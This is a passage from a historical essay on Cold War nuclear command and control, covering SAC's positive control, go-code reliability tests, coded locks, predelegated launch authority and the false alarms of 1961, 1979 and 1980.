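Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst and nuclear war planner, looked into the same question at American air bases in the Pacific. His book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) describes fighter-bomber pilots, not SAC crews. A fighter-bomber typically carried one man, so nobody else on board could disagree with him.

At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg asked a major what his pilots would do if they received no order to execute their mission. According to Knock LA, the major said he thought they would come back and, after a pause, added, "Most of them."

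The pilots had an envelope in the cockpit for checking an order against an eight-digit code. Part of the code was printed on the outside, so a forger who saw the envelope would have fewer digits to guess. If four were printed there, for instance, he would have one chance in 10,000 of guessing the rest, compared with one in 100 million if he had seen none.

A Carnegie Endowment (2018) review of Ellsberg's book recounts a different problem he found at Kadena on Okinawa in 1960. In practice alerts, the pilots got into their aircraft and revved the engines but never took off, because a crash could have caused a partial detonation and scattered radioactive material. A pilot who did take off with a nuclear bomb would therefore have been doing so for the first time, and he might well have concluded that the war had begun. SAC crews were less likely to make this mistake because they had made many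 practice launches.

The officers in charge could also misread a loss of contact. According to the summary by Mal Warwick on Books, the major in Korea could have started a nuclear war if atmospheric disturbance had cut his communications and he had assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked American bases. Bomber crews were supposed to turn back if they heard nothing, but that rule protects against a communications failure only if everyone able to start an attack also responds to silence by stopping.

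In its review, the Independent Institute reports Ellsberg's broader conclusion that people at many levels could have launched a nuclear strike without presidential authorisation. He published these accounts more than 50 years after his visits, and they do not show that SAC was equally lax. SAC's bombers had larger crews, and its launch procedure was built around bombers turning back. But Clawson, who flew for SAC, described the same dependence on the crew.

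### Coded locks

A coded lock prevents a weapon from being used without permission. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes the *permissive action link*, a device in the warhead that disables the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. For bombs and cruise missiles aboard strategic bombers, the manual describes a comparable device, the Code Enable System, which is part of the weapon system rather than the warhead.

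With a permissive action link, headquarters must send the crew an unlocking code as well as proof that the order is genuine. A crew that receives neither can still fly into enemy airspace and cause alarm, but it cannot readily set off its bombs. The manual describes the link as delaying unauthorised people, who might get past it with enough time and skill.

A lock makes it more likely that a genuine order will go unexecuted, because a crew that hears the order but loses part of the unlocking code cannot carry it out. It also does not protect against a sender who misuses the code. But it does prevent a crew from arming and dropping its bombs without a code, which was the possibility that troubled Clawson.

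Political worries about weapons stationed in other countries were a major reason such control devices were developed. A Time history of the briefcase carried with the president for ordering a nuclear attack describes a visit by officials from Congress's atomic energy committee to a NATO base in Europe in December 1959. NATO pilots flew fighter-bombers there, and the officials wanted to see how the United States and its allies shared custody of the base's nuclear bombs.

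It is unclear when SAC's bombers received their locks. Clawson was correcting films about the early 1960s, which suggests that the locks came later, and the Defense Department's manual shows that they existed by December 1996. A friendly 1988 Air Force Magazine feature about life on bomber alert doesn't mention a lock, but it could easily have left that out.

A lock also protects a weapon only while its code stays secret. Knock LA gives the code for American missiles in silos as eight zeros. Former launch officers have said this was the setting in the 1970s, but the Air Force has denied it. If the officers are right, the lock would not have stopped anyone working in a launch centre, so safety there depended on the people, much as it did in Clawson's B-52.

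### The false order in *Fail-Safe*

*Fail-Safe*, a novel by the political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, came out in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. It had sold 280,000 copies when *Time* magazine attacked it, and it did more than any official statement to shape the public's idea of how positive control might go wrong.

The story is set in 1967. SAC sends its bombers to their fail-safe points because of an unidentified aircraft, which turns out to be an airliner off course. Most of the bombers go home. But a component has failed in a machine at Omaha, and a box in a squadron commander's cockpit displays a go-code that matches the secret packets he and his co-pilot carry. He tries to check the order with headquarters, but Soviet jamming blocks his radio, and he takes the jamming as a further sign of war.

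In the Cold War thriller *Fail-Safe*, a commander's six bombers head for Moscow. When the president himself radios to recall them, the commander ignores him because he was trained to treat so late a recall as a Soviet trick. One bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. To convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident, the president orders the destruction of New York.

In British writer Peter George's *Red Alert* (1958), a deranged American general starts the attack on purpose. Stanley Kubrick turned this story into the satirical film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), adding a Soviet "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life in response to any nuclear attack. Daniel Ellsberg says in WTTW's *Daniel Ellsberg Reveals Secrets of America’s ‘Doomsday Machine’* (2017) that Kubrick took the idea from Herman Kahn, Ellsberg's colleague at RAND.

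*Red Alert* and *Fail-Safe* were similar enough to lead to a plagiarism lawsuit, but different failures drive their plots. The attack in *Fail-Safe* is unintended, whereas the general in *Red Alert* abuses authority he really holds. Authentication fails in both stories because the crews receive an order that passes every check they can make.

### Hook's reply

Burdick and Wheeler called their novel's plot "unfortunately, a 'true' story" in their introduction, and claimed that the laws of probability made some such accident eventually certain. This provoked Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, to attack the novel in a magazine review, which he expanded into a pamphlet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). Hook (1964) explained in a letter to the New York Review of Books that he had set out to expose the novel's claim to "truth" in portraying accidental war as inescapable.

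Kenneth Stern, from Hook's department, summarised the central argument in an exchange of letters, *Strangelove & Fail-Safe* (Stern and Brustein, 1964). In the novel, a bomber can start an accidental war because the system lacks a safety precaution, but Stern objected that the real system had it. He did not name the precaution, but it was probably the turn-back rule. Time, which quoted Hook with approval, accused Burdick and Wheeler of "a complete reversal of the actual fail-safe principle".

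Hook also feared the novel's political effects. He argued that if it spread hysteria and the United States cut its defences, the Soviet Union would grow bolder and bargain harder at disarmament talks. Robert Brustein, a critic who had reviewed *Dr. Strangelove*, mocked this reasoning as "exaggerated causality based on an elastic *if*" in his reply to a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues (1964). He thought the book too trivial to deserve a rebuttal.

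Hook had the stronger argument on that last point, because two political scientists who tell the public their story is true should expect somebody to check it. But in the earlier exchange Brustein had called Hook's confidence in the military's controls "consoling, if not altogether convincing". Hook relied on what the government chose to make public, and the Air Force knew a good deal that it had not published.

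### Which premises hold up

Time's charge that the novel reverses the fail-safe principle does not fit Time's own summary of the plot. The bombers in *Fail-Safe* attack because they have received a matching go-code, not because their radios have gone dead, and the turn-back rule never protected against a matching code.

The novel is much less convincing about how the code is sent. A component that fails at random is extremely unlikely to generate a valid code, so it could only release one that the machine already held, and Time reported that SAC had no such machine. Lacklen's decoders and the spoken orders that Time described also suggest that the system relied on people to read and compare codes.

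A controller with access to the codes could also have sent a real order by mistake in place of a test, and the crews would have had good reason to believe it. Whether that one mistake could have led to an attack depends on whether crews really had to wait for a confirming order.

Hook's side has its strongest case on the jamming. Under the procedure Time reported in 1958, a commander who could not check his order with his base would have had to turn back, so Soviet jamming would have stopped the attack instead of encouraging it. But if crews could act on a single message by 1964, as the National Security Archive's account suggests, they did not need to call anyone, and jamming that began after the message arrived would not have saved Moscow.

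Time was right to object to the squadron. SAC's bombers would have flown singly to separate fail-safe points and reached them at different times, so no commander could have led five other aircraft to Moscow based on a message he had received. Each crew would have had to receive and accept the go-code for itself. This requirement helps if a false code reaches one aircraft, but not if headquarters broadcasts it to the whole force.

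The ignored recall is the most believable part of the story. According to Clawson, nothing on the aircraft would have disabled the bombs if a crew missed or rejected a recall. A crew that had just authenticated an attack order would have had good reason to doubt a caller who gave no code, even one who sounded like the president. A coded recall would have removed that doubt, but it is uncertain whether Red Dot 7 was a coded recall.

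Burdick and Wheeler's claim that an accident was certain in the end follows from the laws of probability only if the danger never fades and the system runs for ever. If the chance of an accidental attack is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. SAC's bombers stood on ground alert for 34 years. Over that time, the chance was about 29 per cent if *p* was 1 per cent, and about a third of 1 per cent if *p* was one in 10,000.

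Hook was therefore right that accidental war was not inevitable. But its absence only weakly supports his confidence, because even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, SAC would have had a 71 per cent chance of getting through the whole period without one.

*Time*'s 1958 article said that go orders could be sent only on the president's orders, but declassified records show that Eisenhower had secretly authorized exceptions in advance. Those exceptions fell far short of letting one general send his own bombers to war, as in *Red Alert*, and there is no good evidence that the commander of a single base held a valid go-code. But the article also said that crews checked their orders with base command. If the base commander had gone mad, he or his staff would have been the ones confirming the order.

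## Whether the order would arrive

A crew could check a go-code only if it received one. Crews that heard nothing were to turn back, so in a real war any fault between Omaha and the cockpit that blocked the code would have made a crew turn back despite an order to attack. The Air Force tried to measure how often this would happen, and two very different figures survive. In one, 77 per cent of missions received the code, and in the other, 95 per cent of aircraft did.

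In October 1957 General Power wrote to General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, that redirecting the strike force by high-frequency radio after launch would be "next to impossible". Wainstein and colleagues think he was probably exaggerating, and he had a reason to, since he wanted money for a new radio system. But the existing system did depend on distant overseas stations, which SAC could reach only through indirect channels.

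SAC also had to share the Air Force's global network with other users. During an exercise in August 1957, messages piled up in Japan and the Middle East. On 14 November, Power complained to Air Force headquarters that it was "foolish to spend billions of dollars" on a strike force and then not provide the communications to control it. The Air Force gave him some extra teletype channels but kept refusing him a separate worldwide radio network, saying it would duplicate the existing one.

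### NOAHS ARK

The day after Power wrote that letter, SAC began a test called NOAHS ARK, which ran until 15 January 1958. Planners grouped the alert force's outbound flights into 12 general routes, each with several ground radio stations along it. Some stations used high-frequency radio, which reaches far beyond the horizon, and others used ultra-high-frequency radio, which reaches only aircraft roughly in line of sight.

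SAC headquarters sent a go-code into the Air Force network, which carried it to the ground stations. The crew called selected stations in flight, and a station passed on the code once it was in contact with the crew. The crew had to receive the code before reaching the fail-safe point. After the mission, the crew sent headquarters a list of what it had received.

Crews flew 65 of these missions, and 50 succeeded. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the main causes of failure were poor crew briefings and shortcomings in supporting facilities belonging to the air-defence command and the Air Force's communications service. They do not say how many of the 15 failures each cause accounted for. That breakdown would be useful because SAC could improve its briefings within weeks, while new ground stations took years.

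Arctic communications were bad that winter. A document published by the National Security Archive describes the lines that carried reports south from the radar stations across northern Canada and Alaska. Sixteen companies were involved in them, without a common manual. The link from Barter Island to Anchorage was so poor that nobody passed operational messages over it in the last months of 1957. At one stage as much as 98 per cent of the radar line's traffic reached the air-defence command garbled, though engineers had largely fixed this by the end of 1958. These lines carried incoming warnings rather than outgoing orders, so they may have had little to do with the failures in NOAHS ARK.

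Fifty of the 65 missions succeeded, or 77 per cent. If the missions were independent and equally likely to succeed, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 65 to 85 per cent. The real uncertainty is wider, because one badly briefed squadron or a week of poor radio conditions could have spoiled several missions together. SAC had planned a larger test, in which each numbered air force, a large grouping of bases, would schedule at least six missions on each of the 12 routes, or at least 72 per air force. The 65 missions flown average between five and six per route, too few to show whether some routes were much worse than others.

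NOAHS ARK measured missed orders by checking whether the code arrived. Nobody was jamming the frequencies or bombing the stations during this peacetime test, so the same equipment would probably have done worse in a war.

### The Air Force's 95 per cent

The 95 per cent figure comes from the U.S. Air Force memorandum of March 1958, written less than two months after the test ended. The chief of staff expected to approach 100 per cent soon. If each NOAHS ARK mission had had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of 15 or more failures in 65 missions would have been less than one in a million.

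Both figures may still be right, because the chief of staff counted aircraft while Wainstein and colleagues counted missions, and a mission could involve more than one aircraft. Suppose every mission had five aircraft and SAC recorded a success only if all five received the code. If each aircraft had a 95 per cent chance of receiving it, a mission would succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. The match is striking but proves little, because the number of aircraft per mission and the scoring rule are both unknown. If SAC counted a mission as successful when *any* of its aircraft received the code, the two figures would be even harder to reconcile.

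The chief of staff may also have included flights made after 15 January, by crews who had learned the procedure, or left out aircraft whose equipment failed before the test properly began. He had as much reason to choose a favorable figure as Power had to choose an unfavorable one, because he was defending his decision to let SAC launch on a doubtful warning.

The number of bombers that attack depends on the share of *aircraft* that receive the code. If most of the missions in NOAHS ARK were flown by single aircraft, 77 per cent is the better estimate, and about 30 crews in the first alert force of 129 would miss the go-code, instead of about six.

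### Single-sideband radio

The radio that Power wanted used *single sideband*, a more efficient way of sending speech. An ordinary voice transmitter of the time sent a steady carrier wave and two sidebands, which are mirror-image copies of the speech on either side of the carrier's frequency. The carrier contains no speech, and the second sideband only repeats the first. In the ideal textbook case, a transmitter putting out 600 watts uses 400 for the carrier and 100 for each sideband.

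A single-sideband transmitter leaves out the carrier and one of the sidebands, so all 600 watts can go into the remaining sideband. The signal also takes up half as much of the radio spectrum, which lets the receiver shut out about half the noise. But the receiver has to supply the missing carrier and be tuned accurately, or the voice sounds distorted.

SAC became enthusiastic about single sideband radio in July 1956, when Colonel John Bestic, the head of its communications division, took a set on a flight to the Arctic. From Thule in Greenland he talked to the South Pole, Australia, New Zealand and Pakistan. The signal also got through the northern zone where auroras tend to absorb radio waves, which mattered because SAC's bomber routes crossed the Arctic. In January 1957 B-52s used single sideband on a flight around the world, and their commander found it far superior to the older equipment.

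By December 1957 SAC had 19 single-sideband radio stations linking its commanders to one another. By March 1960 it was also operating another system, with four ground stations, for talking to bombers in flight. Wainstein and colleagues write that SAC could now count on positive control "with a high degree of reliability", but they give no test result for the new system to compare with the 50 missions in 65.

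SAC had only four of these unprotected stations, so a few bombs could have destroyed the system. Blackout was a risk because high-frequency signals travel long distances by bouncing off electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere, and nuclear explosions can disturb those layers so badly that they absorb the signals. Single sideband puts more power into the voice signal, but that cannot help much when the atmosphere is absorbing it.

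### Foxtrot messages

A link that carries only emergency orders may fail without anyone noticing. SAC kept its links in use by sending routine "Foxtrot" messages like those it had sent to crews in the 1958 airborne alert trial.

In DEWLine Adventures' *“Skyking” Emergency Action Message (EAM)*, two men who worked with the northern radar line recall how its stations relayed these messages. Paul Kelley served there in the early 1960s, and Fred Teeter kept notes from his training in the mid-1970s. Operators in Kelley's time called such a message the Noah's Ark message, presumably after the test. It was usually two words and a letter, such as "Silver Cup Charlie".

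A controller at one of the main stations read the message over a voice circuit to the stations under him, with the time and two authentication letters. Each operator looked up that minute in a codebook and compared the letters. If they matched, he accepted the message and gave his initials. He then looked up two new letters for the current minute, broadcast the message by radio, repeated it, and told the next station to begin. Because the letters changed with the time, an enemy could not simply record a broadcast and play it back later.

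Each broadcast told aircraft not to answer, so that they would not give away their positions. If a B-52 called to ask whether there was a message for it, the operator broadcast the current message again instead of replying to the crew. The broadcasts used ultra-high frequency radio, which reaches an aircraft at 40,000 feet from about 250 nautical miles away. At 500 knots, a bomber flying directly over a station would be in range for about an hour.

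A crew that missed an expected message could try another station or frequency while it still had time. The messages may also have helped to hide a real order. SAC's policy was to keep its circuits busy in peacetime, partly so that an enemy listening in would not notice a sudden increase in traffic in an emergency.

Headquarters did not learn who had heard a one-way message. A crew's silence might mean that it was obeying the instruction not to answer, that its radio had failed, or that it had already turned for home. Information about what the aircraft were doing was also slow to reach SAC's underground control centre, where staff in the late 1950s found that the displays were an hour and a half behind events on average, and six hours behind in extreme cases.

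### What a missed message costs

Suppose that SAC launches 100 bombers, and that each crew has a 95 per cent chance of receiving any message sent to it. The go-code goes out only in a real war. Under continue by default, a recall goes out only in a false alarm. On average, the results are:

| | Stop by default | Continue by default |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 100 return | 95 return, 5 attack |
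| Real war | 95 attack, 5 return | 100 attack |

The same radio faults leave five bombers at home in a real war or send five to attack in a false alarm. To choose between the defaults, a planner needs to know how likely each situation is and how bad each error would be. Let *f* be the chance that an alarm is false, *W* the harm from one wrongful attack, and *M* the harm from one missed order. The expected cost of stop by default is (1 − *f*) × 5 × *M*, and the expected cost of continue by default is *f* × 5 × *W*. Stop by default is therefore better when

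*f* × *W* > (1 − *f*) × *M*

Better radios reduce the harm under either default, but they don't affect which default is better, provided that a go-code and a recall are equally likely to get lost. If nine alarms in ten are false, stopping by default is better unless a missed order is more than nine times as harmful as a wrongful attack. If only one alarm in ten is false, stopping by default is still better as long as a wrongful attack is more than nine times as harmful as a missed order. That seems easily true when a missed order means one bomber dropping out of a strike by a hundred, and a wrongful attack means one bomber attacking a country at peace.

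The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this argument without the algebra in his RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He thought a few bombers that had missed a recall would be perhaps the worst way to start a war.

Wohlstetter added that if bombers continued by default, the chance of an accidental war would approach certainty with repeated false alarms. This holds even with excellent radios. If each of 100 crews has a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a recall, the chance that at least one bomber attacks in a single false alarm is about 1 per cent. Over 100 false alarms, it is about 63 per cent.

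The inequality is too simple in one important respect. A recall sent during a false alarm travels through a world at peace, whereas a go-code may have to get through jamming and nuclear explosions. If *r* is the chance of missing a recall in a false alarm and *g* is the chance of missing a go-code in a real war, stop by default is better when

*f* × *r* × *W* > (1 − *f*) × *g* × *M*

Suppose that *r* is 5 per cent but that an enemy has cut off the whole force, so that *g* is 100 per cent. A wrongful attack now has to be 20 times as harmful, relative to a missed order, as it had to be when the two chances were equal. A wrongful attack by one bomber might still be that much worse than one bomber missing its order. But losing all 100 bombers is much worse than 100 times the loss of one, because a Soviet Union that expected to cut off all of SAC's bombers would have less reason to fear attacking.

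### Adding a second link

An obvious remedy for an unreliable link is to add another. If a crew has two links that each work 77 per cent of the time, the rate for missions in NOAHS ARK, and the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5 per cent. The crew would then receive the go-code about 95 per cent of the time. A third link, equally reliable and independent, would raise this to almost 99 per cent.

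The failures in NOAHS ARK were probably not independent in this way. A crew that has the wrong frequencies or does not know when to call may fail on both links. Suppose that 10 per cent of crews are so badly briefed that no link reaches them, and that ordinary faults account for the rest of each link's 23 per cent failure rate. Two links would then deliver the code about 88 per cent of the time instead of 95, and SAC could not raise that above 90 per cent by adding more links.

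Every link began at headquarters in Omaha, so its loss could also make them all fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that a missile destroys headquarters before anyone sends the go-code, and that the links are otherwise 95 per cent reliable. Then out of 100 bombers, either about 95 would attack or none would, with equal probability, for an average of about 47.

SAC understood the danger. In September 1958 it asked for communications that would be harder to disable in one attack because they would not all fail for the same reason: an airborne command post with radio relay aircraft, low-frequency stations protected against blast, rockets that could broadcast emergency messages, and duplicate land lines. A bomb on Omaha would not destroy an aircraft already in flight, and low-frequency signals rely much less on the part of the atmosphere that high-frequency radio needs.

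The Air Force meanwhile spent heavily on a system that lacked this protection. It planned a network of computers and displays, known as 465L, to bring SAC's information up to date. The estimated cost rose from 107 million dollars in 1958 to almost 388 million in 1960. Defense Department officials asked why they should build it if a surprise missile attack would probably destroy it before anyone could use it. SAC answered that it would be worth having for peacetime training alone, which did not persuade them. A later plan to strengthen its four control centres had the same problem, because the lines between the centres would still have been exposed.

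In September 1960 the Winter Study Group, made up of consultants and Air Force officers, thought it too risky to depend entirely on reacting quickly to warning, since the warning might never come or might be false. The group preferred command links that could survive an attack, so that leaders would not have to make snap judgements. With such links, the go-code could still have reached bomber crews after the first missiles had landed.

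### The airborne command post

SAC could set up a command post in an aircraft sooner than it could build a bunker. On 1 July 1960 it put a flying command post on ground alert at Offutt Air Force Base, beside its headquarters. It used five KC-135s, jets normally employed as tankers. By 2 February 1961, crews had made 42 flights without notice, taking off an average of 11.4 minutes after the order.

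That was fast, but a missile launched from a submarine or missed by the radars could have arrived sooner. From 3 February 1961, SAC therefore kept a command post in the air at all times. A general on board stayed in touch with headquarters, Washington and the air-defence command.

He could launch the alert force under positive control on his own authority, but he was to wait for instructions from above before passing on the go-code. If he could reach neither SAC headquarters nor any of the numbered air forces, he could take over as SAC's commander until contact returned. Wainstein and colleagues call the early system's ability to direct the force "rudimentary".

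The aircraft made it more likely that someone would survive to send the code, but it did not by itself determine whether that person had the authority to send it. A general circling over Nebraska with a working radio and no word from Washington could launch every alert bomber, but the crews would fly to their fail-safe points and return home unless someone had given him authority to order an attack.

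### Authority given in advance

Eisenhower had already planned for the possible loss of Washington. In May 1957 he authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him in time. They included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces how officials turned this authorisation into detailed instructions over the next two and a half years.

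SAC's instructions, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, allowed a commander to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States without the president's order only if immediate communication between the president and the Defense Department had become impossible. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor. Each commander also had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

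For positive control, this meant that someone could still authorise the bombers' attack code if Washington was destroyed. It also increased the risk of a wrongful attack, because more people could now start one. A commander deciding whether to attack after losing contact with the president would probably also have lost much of his information about what was happening.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might need more delegation. He wanted only six or seven senior commanders to read the instructions, and wanted them to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, he was particularly concerned that they should not pass the authority down without his specific approval, for example to the general commanding an army in Europe.

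It is unclear how this restriction applied to the general in the airborne command post. If he took over the duties of SAC's commander, he may have taken over the delegated authority too. But he might rank well below anyone Eisenhower had in mind, and the government still withholds much of the instructions. Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept them in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

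### When silence counts as evidence

SAC's crews took silence as a reason to stop. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, Eisenhower's instructions let his commander in the Atlantic assume from silence that the United States had been attacked. The commander first had to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred, and establish that communication was impossible.

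The surviving text also tells him to warn his manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. This suggests that they would have continued unless recalled, at least after he had ordered them to attack. The public parts of SAC's own instructions mention both a loss of contact and an attack that "has in fact occurred", confirmed by set procedures. The withheld passages might change the comparison.

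If an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying headquarters, headquarters becomes the best target. Treating silence as a sign of attack removes that incentive, because retaliation would follow anyway. But communications also fail without an attack. Suppose that on a given day in a crisis there is a 1 per cent chance that an attack has cut off a commander, and a 5 per cent chance that an ordinary fault has. If he hears nothing, the chance that there has been an attack is only about 17 per cent.

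A second kind of evidence helps a great deal. A 1956 RAND study proposed an alarm to tell SAC that a bomb had gone off. Long-distance telephone circuits already carried a continuous signal, and its loss rang a bell at the main exchanges. RAND thought this useful but not enough, because wind, fire or an earthquake could also break a line. It suggested adding detectors for light, radiation or pressure, six to each base, at an initial cost of about 3 million dollars for the whole network. If such detectors had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading, independent of the telephone fault, the commander's 17 per cent would rise to more than 99 per cent when both signs appeared.

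RAND wanted the alarm to trigger evacuation and free local defences to fire, but not to start a nuclear attack by itself. Burr (2012) reports that later American plans, until October 1968, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was accidental or used only conventional weapons.

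President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the orders to allow a limited response and to call for conventional weapons in answer to a conventional attack. In notes of their meeting, published by the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, calls the change essential and says of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The president's disappearance might well have been evidence of an attack, but no one could have inferred from it who had attacked or how large a response made sense.

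A bomber at its fail-safe point had to go on or turn back within minutes because of its fuel, but a missile submarine that hears nothing can stay hidden and keep listening for weeks. In a January 1959 study, the US Navy wanted communications with its future Polaris submarines to be "reliable, secure and rapid, in that order of importance". SAC could hardly have ranked speed last, because its bombers had so little time to receive an order.

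Britain's missile submarines carry orders in case no message ever comes. Each new prime minister writes a *letter of last resort* by hand to the commander of each submarine, who keeps it in a safe. He opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. The full list of checks he must make first is secret, though one is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. His orders may be to retaliate, to hold his fire, to use his own judgement or to place himself under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

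Silence therefore leads to the opening of a letter, which may or may not order an attack. An enemy cannot know what the letter says, so some deterrence remains even if the prime minister has privately decided against revenge. The arrangement also differs from Eisenhower's delegation because the prime minister decides, or hands the decision over, long before anyone knows what kind of war it will be.

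The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the military leadership, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how much of this the system could have done without the officers.

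A leader who trusted Perimeter could also wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation did not depend on his surviving the next half-hour. Positive control had given American presidents a similar chance to wait, but only while the bombers had fuel and the radios worked.

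## False alarms, crises and crashes

SAC designed positive control for bombers that had taken off on a warning that proved false. There is no public evidence that bombers on ground alert ever did this. Time magazine reported in 1958 that SAC's aircraft had never reached their fail-safe points in an emergency scramble set off by unidentified radar contacts. That does not rule out bombers taking off on a real alarm and turning back before those points. Time also wrote that SAC constantly scrambled on both real and test alerts, but did not say how many of the real ones put bombers in the air.

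In three well-documented false alarms, in November 1961, November 1979 and June 1980, SAC readied its bombers but launched none of them. These alarms tested the early steps that RAND had recommended, such as calling in the crews and preparing to take off, but they ended before the turn-back rule applied. Bombers on airborne alert flew home thousands of times without receiving a go-code, but those were routine flights, so they are weaker evidence of what crews would have done after a launch that looked like the start of a war.

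### The dead lines of November 1961

SAC relied on the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of giant radars that included one at Thule in Greenland, to warn of missiles. In October 1960, the Thule radar gave a false alarm when it picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A year later, SAC lost contact with the radars. The Pentagon kept the incident secret for about four months, until Fryklund (1962) reported it in the Washington Star article *4-Minute Nightmare*.

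At five in the morning, lights on a signal board in SAC's underground command post indicated that something was wrong with BMEWS. The officers on duty knew that an enemy might well begin an attack by destroying its radars. They told General Power and tried to check with the air-defence command in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

Power had two possible explanations, a Soviet attack or an equipment fault, and they seemed equally unlikely. The Berlin crisis was at its height, but intelligence officers had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack. SAC had several circuits to each place, and in theory they could not all fail at once.

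Power picked up the red telephone that connected him to every SAC base and ordered the alert bombers to taxi to the runways. Crews ran to aircraft that already had hydrogen bombs aboard. After just over four minutes the lines came back. SAC learned that the radars and Colorado Springs were unharmed, but let the bombers keep moving as a precaution. Twelve and a half minutes after Power's first order, the full alert force, half of SAC's bombers, was waiting to take off. Power then sent the bombers back to routine alert.

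Power had authority to launch these bombers under positive control, and the false alarm was about as convincing as he could have expected, but he held them on the runway, one step short of launch. Fryklund points out that, once launched, the bombers would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that the government would have had at least two hours to check the alarm. Waiting on the runway avoided the hazards of flight and gave the Soviet Union no bombers to see in the air. But by Fryklund's figures, missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic, so the wait would have left the slowest bombers very little time to get away.

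The cause was a design mistake. SAC's backup lines all ran through one point, and the fault occurred there, so more lines through that point would not have helped.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

By the late 1970s, satellites and radars sent warning data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to SAC and to command posts in and near Washington. On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all showed a large Soviet missile attack.

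The attack was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was running simulation software to test its computers, and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, a version that many accounts repeat and the Archive calls a distortion.

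NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and prepared for take-off, and missile crews went on their highest alert. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, and found no sign of an attack from either, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped by making some officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

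The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant called at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

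The Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. The hour of the calls fits June better, because that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. But Brzezinski's colleague Robert Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape in the computer, which fits November. On either date, SAC had not launched the bombers Brzezinski was asking about.

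### The faulty chip of June 1980

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree in places. In Washington time, the main steps were roughly these:

- 2:25 a.m.: SAC's display shows two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it shows 200.
- 2:27: SAC's duty controller sends all alert crews to their bombers and tankers and tells them to start their engines.
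- 2:28 to 2:29: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- 2:31: SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- 2:37 to 2:39: The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles, and its duty officer calls a conference of the command posts.
- 2:49: He raises this to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers.
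- 2:51: The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- 2:54: NORAD formally confirms that there is no threat.
- 2:58: SAC ends its alert.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms that summer and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts.

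NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from that day, says only that "some" crews did so. SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes, about 13 minutes after the command posts had closed their conference. The 2023 reconstruction criticises SAC for sounding the alarm at all, since everyone already knew that the system was producing false messages.

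The fault was in a chip that cost about 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the missiles that had appeared on SAC's screens.

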